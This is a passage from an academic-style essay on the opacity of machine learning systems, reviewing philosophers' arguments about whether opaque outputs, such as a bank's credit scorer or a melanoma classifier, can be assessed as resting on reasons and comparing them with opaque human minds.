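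This makes step 2 less plausible, though the regulator still has to learn something about the system itself, namely which pattern it responds to. She can describe the pattern in words such as "born abroad" and may be able to find it by varying the inputs. Knowing the pattern is different from knowing the mechanism, and step 2 seems convincing partly because "what inside the system produced it" can refer to either the pattern or the mechanism.

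Creel distinguishes three things a skilled person can know about a program: its algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs; how the code carries out that algorithm; and what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and with particular data. Someone can know one of these without the others. Programmers wrote every line of the large climate models, but over the years they added patches that had no basis in theory to make the parts work together, so they may no longer know exactly which algorithm the whole model follows. Training produces a deep network's algorithm, so its engineers may never have known it. Creel says that such systems contain the information needed to produce an output, but not always in the form of reasons a human can understand.

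Opacity about the algorithm comes closest to hiding a system's considerations, because a rule such as "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half her income" would be part of the algorithm. But an applicant's best complaint may concern the run, as when the bank's figure for Lucie's debts included a loan she had paid off. The bank could easily reveal that mistake by printing the data the scorer used for her, but even a perfect description of the algorithm would not reveal it. Runs also matter when people question a language model. If the company replaces the model after it answers but before a user objects, a different system replies to the objection.

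### Søgaard on where opacity comes from

People have blamed the opacity of deep networks on at least five of their properties. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks which of these are enough to make a system opaque. He calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts cannot, upon inspection, say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it *training-opaque* if they cannot, upon inspection, say how, in general, its weights resulted from its training data. A doctor can defend a cancer diagnosis in two similar ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier cancer patients.

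Søgaard's test is to take a simple model that everyone finds transparent, add one of the five properties, and see whether the model becomes opaque. One of his simple models is a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. Another is a small naive Bayes classifier. For a lender, this would count how often each feature occurred among people who repaid and among people who did not, and combine the resulting probabilities as if the features were independent. He reaches these verdicts:

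| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a very large number of weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Its values vary smoothly, not in separate steps | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output is not a simple weighted sum of its inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its hidden units have no meaning that anyone assigned to them | No | No |
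| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order is certain to make no difference |

Continuity fails the test because naive Bayes uses probabilities, which vary smoothly, yet a small naive Bayes model is easy to follow. Nonlinearity fails because decision trees are nonlinear. Søgaard adds that people cope with nonlinear rules in everyday life, such as a tax that applies only above a certain income. The lender's two-unit network is also nonlinear, but three short formulas describe it completely.

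Size can produce inference-opacity. Søgaard imagines a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. For a short review, one can explain the output by saying that eight positive words outweighed four negative ones. As the reviews grow longer, the list of words that mattered becomes too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory, although each word's contribution is still simple. Size does not produce training-opacity, because each number in even an enormous naive Bayes classifier comes from a count that someone could repeat.

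One objection is that networks are opaque because they combine all five properties. Søgaard replies that some deep networks lack one or more of them, and that he has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties. He offers the bold hypothesis that none exist, but admits that he has not proved that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

But his definition concerns what a model does in general, and Lucie is asking about one refusal. A balanced decision tree with about a million possible endings reaches each one after only twenty yes-or-no questions, since 2^20 = 1,048,576. Nobody could keep the whole tree in mind, but Lucie could read her twenty questions and answers in a minute. The scorer has no such short path, because any of its connections may contribute to any refusal. So the number of elements that contribute to a single output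 matters more for assessing it than the size of the model does.

Søgaard's verdict on instrumentality also leaves out whether a network's output rests on a good reason. He compares hidden units to quantities such as mass, which one can compute from volume and density, and says that a hidden unit with two inputs is no harder to grasp. That is true of the arithmetic. But suppose a small network subtracts the last digit of an applicant's telephone number from her income, and refuses credit when the result is low. The network would be completely transparent, so anyone could say exactly why it refused her, but nobody could see how this counted in favour of refusing. Removing opacity lets people see what a system based its output on, but they still have to judge whether that was a good reason.

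### Why the order of training matters

An invented example shows how incrementality produces training-opacity. A lender scores applicants on income and savings, each measured as a distance above or below the average. The score is a weighted sum of the two figures, both weights start at zero, and a score above zero means "approve". Whenever a past applicant who repaid her loan scores zero or less, the training program adds her income figure to the income weight and her savings figure to the savings weight. The lender has two past applicants who repaid, Ada, with income 2 and savings 1, and Bea, with income 1 and savings 2.

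If Ada's file comes first, the weights become (2, 1). Bea then scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, which is correct, so the weights don't change. If Bea's file comes first, the weights become (1, 2), Ada scores 4, and the weights again stay the same. Both systems are right about Ada and Bea, and further training on the two files wouldn't change either system. But a new applicant with an income of 2 and savings of −3 scores 4 − 3 = 1 on the first system and 2 − 6 = −4 on the second. The first approves her and the second refuses her, only because they were trained on the same files in a different order.

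A real network trains on millions of examples, and its developers often don't record their order. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how a network learns. It compares learning to the complex systems that natural scientists study, in which small initial differences can have large effects, results feed back into the system, and the effect of a change depends on its context.

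Training-opacity does not hide what led to a particular output. Søgaard observes that a network with randomly drawn weights could, by extraordinary coincidence, be identical to a trained one. The two would work the same way and be equally hard to understand, though only one had a training history. That history also does not settle whether a consideration is a good one, but it can give grounds for doubt. If the applicant whom the second system refused learned that the order of two files had decided her case, she could reasonably ask why anyone should prefer its weights to the other system's.

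### Short accounts of large networks

If size is what makes a network inference-opaque, people need a smaller account of it. Søgaard compares the task to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full page. Removing weights that do little is not enough, because if engineers remove nineteen out of every twenty from a network with a million weights, 50,000 remain. He proposes choosing the stand-in model for which the following sum is smallest:

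disagreement with the original network + λ × number of weights in the stand-in

The number λ expresses how much people care about brevity. Suppose a stand-in with three weights disagrees with the scorer about 8 per cent of applicants, and one with 300 weights disagrees about 1 per cent. If λ is 0.001, the sums are 0.083 and 0.31, so the short account is better. If λ is 0.0001, they are 0.0803 and 0.04, so the long one is better. The right λ depends on how much detail Lucie or the regulator can use, not on anything about the scorer.

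Søgaard calls a stand-in faithful if it agrees with the original, but his formula compares only their outputs. A stand-in could agree with the scorer about every applicant but reach its answers in a different way, as the two devices that displayed "odd" and "even" did. It would then predict Lucie's refusal but might be wrong about what led to it. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accepts a similar limitation. He says that explanations of deep networks are often easy to interpret without resting on a fuller account that is faithful to the computation, and he thinks this approach is broadly right. That may be reasonable if an applicant wants to know what to change before she applies again, but it is not enough if she wants to know whether the bank's printed sentence is true.

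In 2025 Raleigh and Knoks, philosophers at the University of Luxembourg, returned to the notion of opacity, citing Søgaard and Creel alongside experiments on how language models add and compare numbers. Such experiments matter for the phrase "upon inspection" in Søgaard's definitions, because an expert who only reads through a network's weights will usually learn less than one who alters its internal states, as the researchers did with the Othello network. So a network can be inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition even when people know something important about what produces its outputs. This is another reason to be careful with step 3, the claim that nobody can know, because it leaves the means of knowing unspecified.

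### Outputs that suggest where to look

A network's output can lead people to reasons of their own even when nobody can explain it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, bases his account on a distinction that philosophers of science have drawn since Hans Reichenbach in 1938. Scientists come up with ideas, by whatever means, in the context of discovery, and show that an idea is correct in the context of justification. Duede argues that opacity causes trouble mainly when people treat a network's output as a finding that itself needs justification.

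One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that certain geometric properties of a knot were connected with an algebraic property called its signature, but this was too vague to prove. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, which suggested that a connection existed. By measuring how sensitive the network's errors were to each input, they found that its predictions depended mostly on three geometric quantities, and from these they formed a conjecture. They then constructed unusual knots that violated the conjecture, revised it, and proved the revised version. Anyone who doubts the result can check the proof, which does not mention the network.

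One could object that measuring the inputs' influence already made the network less opaque. Duede replies that the inputs were in plain view from the start, and that the mathematicians could have found the important ones more slowly by trying different combinations. In his other example, scientists trained a network to forecast where aftershocks follow an earthquake, and nobody interpreted it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.85, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The scientists compared its forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant, and none of them was among the network's inputs or outputs. The improved theory rests on physics and its own success at prediction, so it does not matter whether the network represented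 these quantities.

A bank could use its scorer in the same way. If a low score leads a loan officer to check Lucie's file and the officer finds two unpaid loans, she can refuse credit because of the loans and defend that reason if Lucie challenges it. But the officer must be willing to approve Lucie if she finds nothing. If she would have refused anyone with a low score and searched the file only for a reason to record, the unpaid loans may be a good reason to refuse without being the reason she acted on.

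### A record in place of an inspection

People often want to rely on the output itself. Duede doubts that they can properly do so in science without knowing the network's logic. He grants that good results on new data give inductive support (support from past cases), but he thinks this usually falls short of what most disciplines require. He also says that nobody has yet established another way to show that a network is reliable.

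The philosopher Juan Durán and his colleagues are more optimistic. In 2018 he and Nico Formanek defended computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque computation if they have good grounds for thinking the process usually gives correct results. These grounds include tests of the program against known answers, checks that its results hold when its assumptions change slightly, its record of success and failure, and the judgement of experts in the field. Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the view to medical AI in 2021. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* builds on their work and that of others because it covers the scientific method around an algorithm as well as the algorithm itself.

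A short calculation shows how a record can support belief without any inspection. Suppose that 10 per cent of the moles that doctors send to a clinic are melanomas. The clinic's network flags 90 per cent of the melanomas and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless moles. By Bayes' theorem, which tells people how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, the probability that a flagged mole is a melanoma is

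(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 67 per cent.

Out of 1,000 moles, the network flags 90 melanomas and 45 harmless moles, so two thirds of the flagged moles are melanomas. The flag raises the probability of melanoma from 10 to 67 per cent, which is surely a reason for a biopsy. The calculation uses three numbers, and anyone can estimate them by comparing past outputs with laboratory results.

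However, the numbers hold only for moles and photographs like those in the record. Zednik retells a well-known story, probably untrue, about a network that was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. Its training photographs showed the friendly tanks in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network learned to recognise the weather. On similar photographs its record would have been excellent. The clinic's network might likewise respond to the rulers that doctors place beside worrying moles. If it were used at a clinic that puts a ruler in every picture, and flagged 20 per cent of the harmless moles there, the probability would fall to 0.09 ÷ 0.27, or 33 per cent. The new clinic could find this out by testing the network on its own photographs, but someone who knew what the network responded to could have predicted it.

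Opacity also makes it harder to combine an output with other evidence. Suppose a doctor sees a blue-white patch on a mole, and 10 per cent of moles with such a patch are melanomas. If the network flags every mole that has a patch, harmless or not, she learns nothing new about this one from the flag, and the probability stays at 10 per cent. If she applies the clinic's general figures to that 10 per cent and gets 67 per cent, she has counted the patch twice. To avoid this, she needs either the network's record for moles with patches or some idea of what the network responds to.

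The amount of evidence needed depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when the risks are greater, scientists who want to explain something with a model must meet higher standards both for testing the model against the world and for making its inner workings transparent. For example, a track record good enough for sorting holiday photographs may not be enough for deciding who gets a biopsy.

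### What a record leaves out

A good track record is a reason to believe an output, but it does not supply the considerations behind it. If the patient asks why the doctor thinks the mole is dangerous, the doctor can answer that the network flagged it and that two thirds of the moles it flags are melanomas. This answer supports the diagnosis, but it would be the same for any other flagged mole. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) draws a related distinction between knowing how to do something and "knowledge with a rationale". It argues that deep networks produce know-how but, because they are opaque, do not in general produce knowledge with a rationale.

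Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025) makes a similar case about scientific understanding. Researchers using hardly any knowledge of how weather works have trained networks to forecast it almost as well as a leading conventional model. Someone who learns from such a network that Thursday will be cold may be justified in believing it, but she does not yet understand why it will be cold. Beisbart says she would need a correct explanation that she justifiably accepts and can reason with. The network would have to contain such an explanation, and scientists typically do not know whether it does.

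Explaining why something is so is not quite the same as giving reasons to believe it. A blue-white patch supports the diagnosis of melanoma without explaining how the melanoma arose. So the doctor could have reasons to offer even if the network gave her no understanding of the disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that even in science, understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting the model with the thing it models, rather than by opacity. She thinks scientists can gather this evidence without examining the network's internal workings.

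When people believe one another, they also rely on claims whose grounds they do not know, as Ben did when Ana told him about the last bus. Ben could refer a challenger to Ana, and the doctor can likewise send her patient to the people who tested the network, who can defend its error rates. But if nobody knows what the network responds to, the testers cannot say what about this mole supports the diagnosis, and there may be nobody else to ask. The patient can still dispute the record or have another doctor examine the mole, but nobody has put forward the considerations behind the output for her to dispute.

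The kinds of opacity therefore affect the three questions about an output differently:

| What people lack | Is the output evidence for its user? | Is the stated reason the one that moved the system? | Does the system take part in giving reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a secret system | Outsiders cannot tell unless someone independent checks the record | Outsiders cannot test this, even if the system is simple | Secrecy does not decide this, but the owner can keep people from challenging the system |
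| Technical skill | Yes, if experts can vouch for the record | Experts can investigate on their behalf | Makes no difference |
| A grasp of the whole computation | It can be, but changed conditions and double counting are harder to notice | This is the main obstacle, though experiments can give partial answers | Does not decide this, since people can observe how the system handles challenges |
| The training history | It can be, but people may not know where the record stops applying | Makes no difference to what moved this output | Does not rule it out, since speakers also begin with mere training |
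| Details of the particular run | A wrong input can make the output worthless | People need these details, which the operator can often supply | Matters if someone replaces the system between a claim and a challenge |

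## From 2019: the comparison with opaque human minds

Step 2 of the argument from opacity claims that people must know what inside a system produced an output before they can assess the output as resting on reasons. Probably the strongest objection is that if this held for every reasoner, nobody could ever have assessed a human being's reasons. A doctor who thinks a mole looks dangerous cannot describe what happened among her nerve cells as she looked at it. Her patients can still ask what worries her about the mole, and judge her answer well enough to decide whether they want a second opinion. People gave and challenged reasons in this way for thousands of years before anybody knew that brains contain nerve cells.

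### The double-standard argument

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) uses this comparison to argue against proposals for regulating AI. One proposal came from a British House of Lords committee, which concluded in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions, even if this delayed some uses of deep neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that human decision-makers do not meet this standard either.

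Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much the week before and is saving for a house. Her friends need no more explanation than that, and a list of her brain states would only confuse them. In Dennett's terms, the explanation belongs to the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think that judges and officials explain their decisions in the same way, and that an algorithm's decisions should be explained this way too. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest premium if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. She could understand this and act on it without seeing the algorithm's weights.

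They also argue that human explanations leave a lot out. A lender may take to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and never mention it. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and look for a precedent afterwards. Even when a judge states how much weight she gave each sentencing factor, nobody can see how she arrived at those weights.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning in order to reject it:

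1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So this worry is a mistake.

An opponent of step 2 does not need the first of these premises. She needs only the fact that people assess one another's reasons without knowing the mechanism, which would be true even if brains turned out to be much easier to understand than networks.

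But the argument does need a further premise to get from people to networks. A patient who hears her doctor mention an uneven border already knows roughly what people can see and what doctors learn in training. She can be fairly sure that the doctor did not base the diagnosis on a ruler in the photograph, as a network might have. Someone could therefore give up step 2 as a general rule and keep it for unfamiliar kinds of system, but would then have to show that only knowledge of the mechanism can make up for the lack of familiarity. This seems doubtful, because a clinic can also take the ruler out of the photograph and see whether the output changes.

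Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people demand more of machines because they overestimate how transparent other people are. In a psychological study that Young (2022) described for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly concluded that people wrongly believe they understand how human beings decide. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on what is at stake, and they would accept a stricter one for machines that could be far more accurate and less biased than people.

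### Lucie's question about a number

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the network. In its story, the scorer gives Lucie 550 out of a possible 1,000, and the bank lets her watch the calculation. She points to a unit in the middle of the network whose first output is 13,483 and asks what this number means for her creditworthiness. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself.

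Cappelen and Dever conclude that studying a network's computational structure will not lead anyone to the space of reasons. They defend a form of externalism, the view that the meaning of a word or state depends partly on its connections to the outside world. On this view, an output of 550 is a credit score partly because programmers trained the network on millions of old cases that human credit assessors had scored. With different training data, the same program might have judged people's political affiliation instead. An engineer who knew every multiplication behind 550, but nothing about the network's history or use, could not tell that the number had anything to do with loans.

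Strictly speaking, this implies only that knowing the mechanism is insufficient. It could still be necessary, as step 2 requires, because people might need both the weights and the history. The argument also applies only to computational structure studied on its own. Researchers found a representation of the Othello board inside a network by matching the network's internal values to the squares of an actual game. An externalist can accept this result, because the researchers looked outside the network as well as inside it. Still, if the weights alone don't reveal what any state is about, it is less clear why assessing a reason should have to begin with them.

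The comparison with people is also relevant to the scorer's training, because the scorer learned to match the scores of human assessors, who may not have known why they gave those scores.

### Stockings and photographs

Two experiments come up often in this debate. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the first in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, laid out four pairs of nylon stockings, and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so each should have attracted about a quarter of the choices if position made no difference. But 40 per cent of people chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left.

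When the interviewers asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. They thought people explain their judgements using general ideas about plausible causes, much as an observer would.

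Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the second experiment in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. Each person saw fifteen pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter on the most generous count. Most explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have.

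An explanation that cites earrings cannot be right about the original choice if the face the person chose had none. Johansson and colleagues also compared explanations given after a swap with explanations of real choices, and found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were. So a listener could not have used the confidence or detail of an explanation to tell whether it was true.

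### Criticism of the experiments

In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks objected to the usual reading of the stocking study. If shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the last, they would tend to choose one on the right without treating position as a reason. A shopper who denied that position had influenced her would be correct about how she had compared the stockings, though unaware that the order had affected her choice. She could still be wrong to say that her pair had a finer knit, since all four were the same, but that would be a mistake about the stockings. If the knit looked finer to her, she may have reported her motivating reason accurately.

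The photograph experiment is limited in a different way, because participants did not state any reason for their initial choice before the swap, as Peters (2022) points out in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. The experiment showed that they overlooked the swap and then explained a choice they had not made, but it did not measure how often people are right when they explain a choice that nobody has tampered with.

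Neither experiment supports the claim that human beings are *as* opaque as deep networks. Both involved quick judgements about things that mattered little to the people judging, unlike a diagnosis that a doctor makes after writing down her grounds for it. Peters points out that Zerilli and colleagues start from the claim that people are frequently mistaken about their motives and draw the much stronger conclusion that human decisions are no more transparent than algorithmic ones. The philosopher Cameron Buckner reasons similarly when he uses the photograph experiments to argue that an unbiased assessment would rate people and deep networks as similarly transparent.

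If people often state reasons that did not motivate them, one could conclude either that networks are no worse than people or that everyone should trust human explanations less. If a lender refuses an applicant because of his accent, it does not help the applicant to learn that a network might have done the same.

For step 2, how the experimenters got their results matters more than how often people go wrong. Both teams tested stated reasons by controlling what people saw, without examining anyone's brain. Nisbett and Wilson used identical stockings, so differences in quality could not explain the choices. Johansson and colleagues knew which photograph each person had pointed to, so they could rule out earrings as the reason. A bank can likewise test the explanation "debts too high" by rerunning the scorer with different debts.

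### Peters on living up to a stated reason

Peters's main reply to the comparison concerns what people do after stating a reason. He draws on a view called mindshaping, which the philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki helped develop. On this view, someone who says "I believe the bridge is unsafe" both reports a state she has found in herself and takes on a social role. Others will expect her to keep off the bridge and warn her children about it, and will criticise her if she then drives across it. Since most people try to meet such expectations, what they say about themselves tends to become true.

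Peters applies this to reasons. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with less experience, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she has to start treating experience as important, even if it played no part in her first decision.

Later photograph experiments support this. When researchers asked people to choose again between the same faces, those who had defended a swapped photograph kept choosing the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In a study of political opinions, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about how they had rated a policy statement. Many did not notice and defended a view they had not expressed. Their opinions shifted toward that view, and the shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

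An explanation program attached to a network has no such effect on the network. Peters illustrates this with a system that uses ethnicity to predict whether convicts will reoffend, while a second program explains its predictions by age. An example with invented numbers shows how such an explanation could seem accurate. Suppose the system assesses 1,000 prisoners, 500 of them from an ethnic minority, and labels everyone in the minority, and no one else, a high risk. In the minority, 450 prisoners are young, compared with 50 of the other 500. The rule "young prisoners are a high risk" then agrees with the system about the 450 young prisoners in the minority and the 450 older ones outside it. It correctly predicts 90 per cent of the system's outputs, although age is never the system's reason.

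The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A human official who gave the same false explanation might, under pressure from her colleagues, begin to judge prisoners by their age, which would make her explanation accurate. Peters adds that engineers have good reason not to build this kind of feedback into a network. If the simple explanation controlled the decisions, nobody would need the complex network, and its extra accuracy would be lost.

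Peters accepts that people can't change the causes of their past decisions. This is a serious limit. If the official has already labelled a prisoner a high risk because of his ethnicity, he gains nothing when she uses age from now on. Self-regulation can also lead people to act on a reason they have stated, whether or not it was a good one. In the experiments on swapped photographs, people lived up to reasons that they had acquired through a trick.

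Peters also argues that people must be fairly reliable about their reasons, because others don't often accuse them of inconsistency. That inference seems weak, because a rejected job applicant rarely sees the other applicants' files and so usually can't tell if the recruiter didn't apply the stated reason to them. Peters expects self-regulation to work best where others check a person's decisions closely, as in medicine and the courts. He also knew of no study that directly compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

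Peters also describes a difference in where opaque judgements come from. A medical student learns explicit grounds for a diagnosis. After years of practice she recognises the disease at a glance and may no longer be able to say how, but her judgement began in reasons that her teachers could defend. A network finds correlations by itself, without starting from such reasons. Peters admits that people also absorb prejudices through training, so this origin doesn't guarantee that a judgement is sound. His contrast is also less clear for a network like Lucie's scorer, which learned from human assessors' scores. Some of those assessors may have had good grounds for their scores, but the scorer wasn't given those grounds.

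### Holding a language model to its reasons

Peters wrote about systems in which one program decides and another explains. When a company uses a language model to screen job applications, the same model can both decide and explain. After it writes "I rejected her because she has too little experience", that sentence becomes part of the input for its next answer. So a stated reason can influence the model's later decisions in the same conversation, which is the feedback that Peters found missing.

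An experiment like Strandberg's could help to test whether it has this influence in practice. Researchers could let a model reject an applicant and then insert an explanation as if the model had written it. The explanation would be "too little experience" in half of the conversations and "no foreign language" in the other half. In every conversation, the model would then choose between the same two new applicants, one with long experience but no foreign language and the other with a foreign language but little experience. If the model preferred the experienced applicant after the first explanation and the applicant with a foreign language after the second, the stated reason would be affecting its decisions.

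The researchers would need a further comparison, in which the same sentence comes from the user. A model that follows any preference in the text, whoever expressed it, is following an instruction rather than acting consistently with its own earlier statement. They should also challenge the stated reason, sometimes with a good objection and sometimes with a bad one. A recruiter who is guided by reasons gives up a reason when someone shows that it is bad, but not merely because someone complains.

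Even a model that passed these tests would differ from Peters's recruiter. Her statement on Monday binds her on Tuesday, whoever she is talking to. A model's statement affects only its own conversation, unless the software saves it and supplies it again later. The same model can hold thousands of conversations at once and give different reasons in each, and no user would see the inconsistency. The company could insert a written policy into every conversation, but then the company would be keeping the model consistent.

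Peters's contrast therefore holds for a credit scorer with a separate explanation program but is less sharp for a language model, which may be able to keep its later decisions within a conversation consistent with a reason it has stated. That consistency would not show that the reason produced the first rejection, just as the recruiter's later consistency does not show what she was thinking when she read the first file.

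### Institutions and designers

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure defends a different standard for machines. According to Peters, Maclure argues that courts and other public bodies subject human decisions to norms and checks that can compensate for the limits of individual minds, and that algorithmic decisions lack this support. For instance, a judge may misunderstand her own motives, but she has to publish reasons that other lawyers can attack and a higher court can reject. Peters thinks this reply concedes too much because it does not dispute the opponent's claim about individuals. He thinks a person can be more transparent than a network even without institutional support.

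Zerilli and colleagues had already questioned how much institutions achieve. They note that appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of a witness, and that judges seem to be as vulnerable as jurors to prejudicial news coverage. They also cite a 1978 study in which Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. People agreed more often when the request included "because I have to make copies", although this gave no real reason. The study is weak evidence about courts, and the empty reason stopped helping when the experimenters asked for a bigger favour.

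Institutions can also put safeguards around a network. A bank could publish the scorer's error rates, let applicants correct their data, and have a loan officer review each refusal. But the bank could not call the scorer before an appeal panel and ask why it refused Lucie, so someone would have to investigate and answer on its behalf.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also defend a stricter standard for algorithms, but their reason is that people design them. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. An automatic system relied heavily on a single sensor. When the sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards, the system pushed its nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. But the engineers most needed to know that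 one faulty sensor was enough to produce the false "belief", and this description leaves that out.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour sometimes needs a similar explanation, for example when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But scientists often cannot explain a person's decisions by the design of her brain, whereas engineers can often examine and change an algorithm. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control gives people more responsibility for what algorithms do, so people should by default demand more transparency from algorithms. They also doubt that intentional explanations are always available. A network that recognises dogs may depend on a complicated arithmetical combination of pixel values that matches no human concept, in which case nobody could state its "belief" in words.

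The aircraft example is a good argument for inspecting designs, but it gives only limited support to step 2. An investigator can criticise the system without a complete account of it. She only needs to know that it relied on one sensor, which she could learn from the design documents or by feeding the system a false reading in a simulator. She can then object, as she might to a careless pilot, that a single reading was too little evidence.

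### Reasons for the person who decides

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ask what someone needs from a system when they will have to answer for the result. Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager who uses a program to help him fill a senior post. He has placed April, a Black applicant, in his top three because of her experience, excellent grades from Yale, knowledge of a foreign language and work abroad. The program leaves her out of its top three and gives no explanation.

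Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, and he can imagine two explanations for the disagreement. The program may be biased against Black women, or it may have found a pattern he missed, for instance that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. He can't tell which is true, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues connect this with a common condition on moral responsibility, that a person must be in a position to know what she is doing. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes her neighbour through a fault nobody could foresee is not to blame for the death. Similarly, if Herbert follows a biased program without being able to discover the bias, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, so perhaps nobody is responsible for the discrimination.

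Baum and colleagues accept that Herbert can sometimes settle a disagreement with the program by trusting whichever of them has the better record, but this fails when their records are equally good. Suppose that Herbert and the program each judge 70 per cent of applicants correctly, that every judgement is a yes or a no, and that their mistakes are independent. The program is right and Herbert wrong in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent of cases, and the reverse happens in another 21 per cent. So when they disagree, each is right half the time. If the program's accuracy were 80 per cent, it alone would be right in 24 per cent of cases and Herbert alone in 14 per cent, so the program would be right in 24 ÷ 38, or about 63 per cent, of their disagreements. Herbert would then have some ground for following it, but he would still not know whether it was wrong about April.

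Baum and colleagues want the program to state its motivating reasons, and how strongly it weighs each, so that Herbert can locate the disagreement. The disagreement may be about the facts, for instance if he has overestimated April's experience, or only about what those facts count in favour of. In one version of the story, Herbert and the program both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The program no longer counts the Yale degree in April's favour and treats the bribe as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, thinks a rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company. Once he knows how the program treated the bribe, he can reconsider his view or stick to it, and either way he can answer for what he does.

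Baum and colleagues define a program's motivating reasons by their function. A piece of information is a motivating reason if it plays the right kind of part in producing the recommendation, whether or not the program is aware of anything. They admit that these reasons may be hard to find in a deep network, or too complex for people to grasp. They suggest building a simpler system that gives roughly the same recommendations for similar applicants and identifying the reasons from that system.

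This suggestion has the same problem as the example of the prisoners' ages. A simpler system could match the program's recommendations by using work experience, while the program itself relied on something correlated with being a Black woman. Herbert would then receive a respectable explanation, drop his suspicion and discriminate against April after all. He would be worse off than with no explanation, because he would think he knew what he was doing. The proposal therefore needs a test of whether the stated reasons are the ones the program relied on.

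### Justification without motives

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people should stop asking opaque systems for motivating reasons. An explanation of a decision, they say, has to supply the reasons that moved the decision-maker, and current methods cannot supply them for opaque systems. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply without looking inside the system.

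They criticise methods such as LIME, which explains a single output by fitting a simple formula to the network's behaviour around that case. If a bank refuses Steve a loan, LIME may produce a formula according to which a higher income would have changed the answer. The formula for another applicant, Stacey, may be different, because a straight line that fits a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation. That may be too harsh, since a formula can be correct about small changes to Steve's figures without holding for Stacey, just as each of the small network's three formulas held only for some applicants. But someone still has to check that the formula accurately describes how the output varies near Steve's case.

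Babic and colleagues illustrate their own proposal with the example of an American appeal court. The appeal judge asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the reasons in her written opinion are sound. He may suspect that her past as a prosecutor makes her favour the police, but he does not try to find out what really motivated her decision.

They apply the same approach to a queue for kidney transplants. Suppose a network ranks 50 Black patients who are in their twenties and in good health, and 50 white patients who are in their fifties and in poor health. It puts all the white patients first, and a Black patient called Tom comes 57th. Tom can object without knowing the network's weights. He can ask what could justify this order, given how long each patient would probably benefit from a kidney and that race should not count.

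Babic and colleagues consider the defence that the order came from a fair lottery. They think a lottery could justify an unequal result in some emergencies, though probably not for kidneys. Tom could also reply that a fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10^29 attempts. So he can sometimes use the outcomes to rule out a claim about the process without inspecting the process itself.

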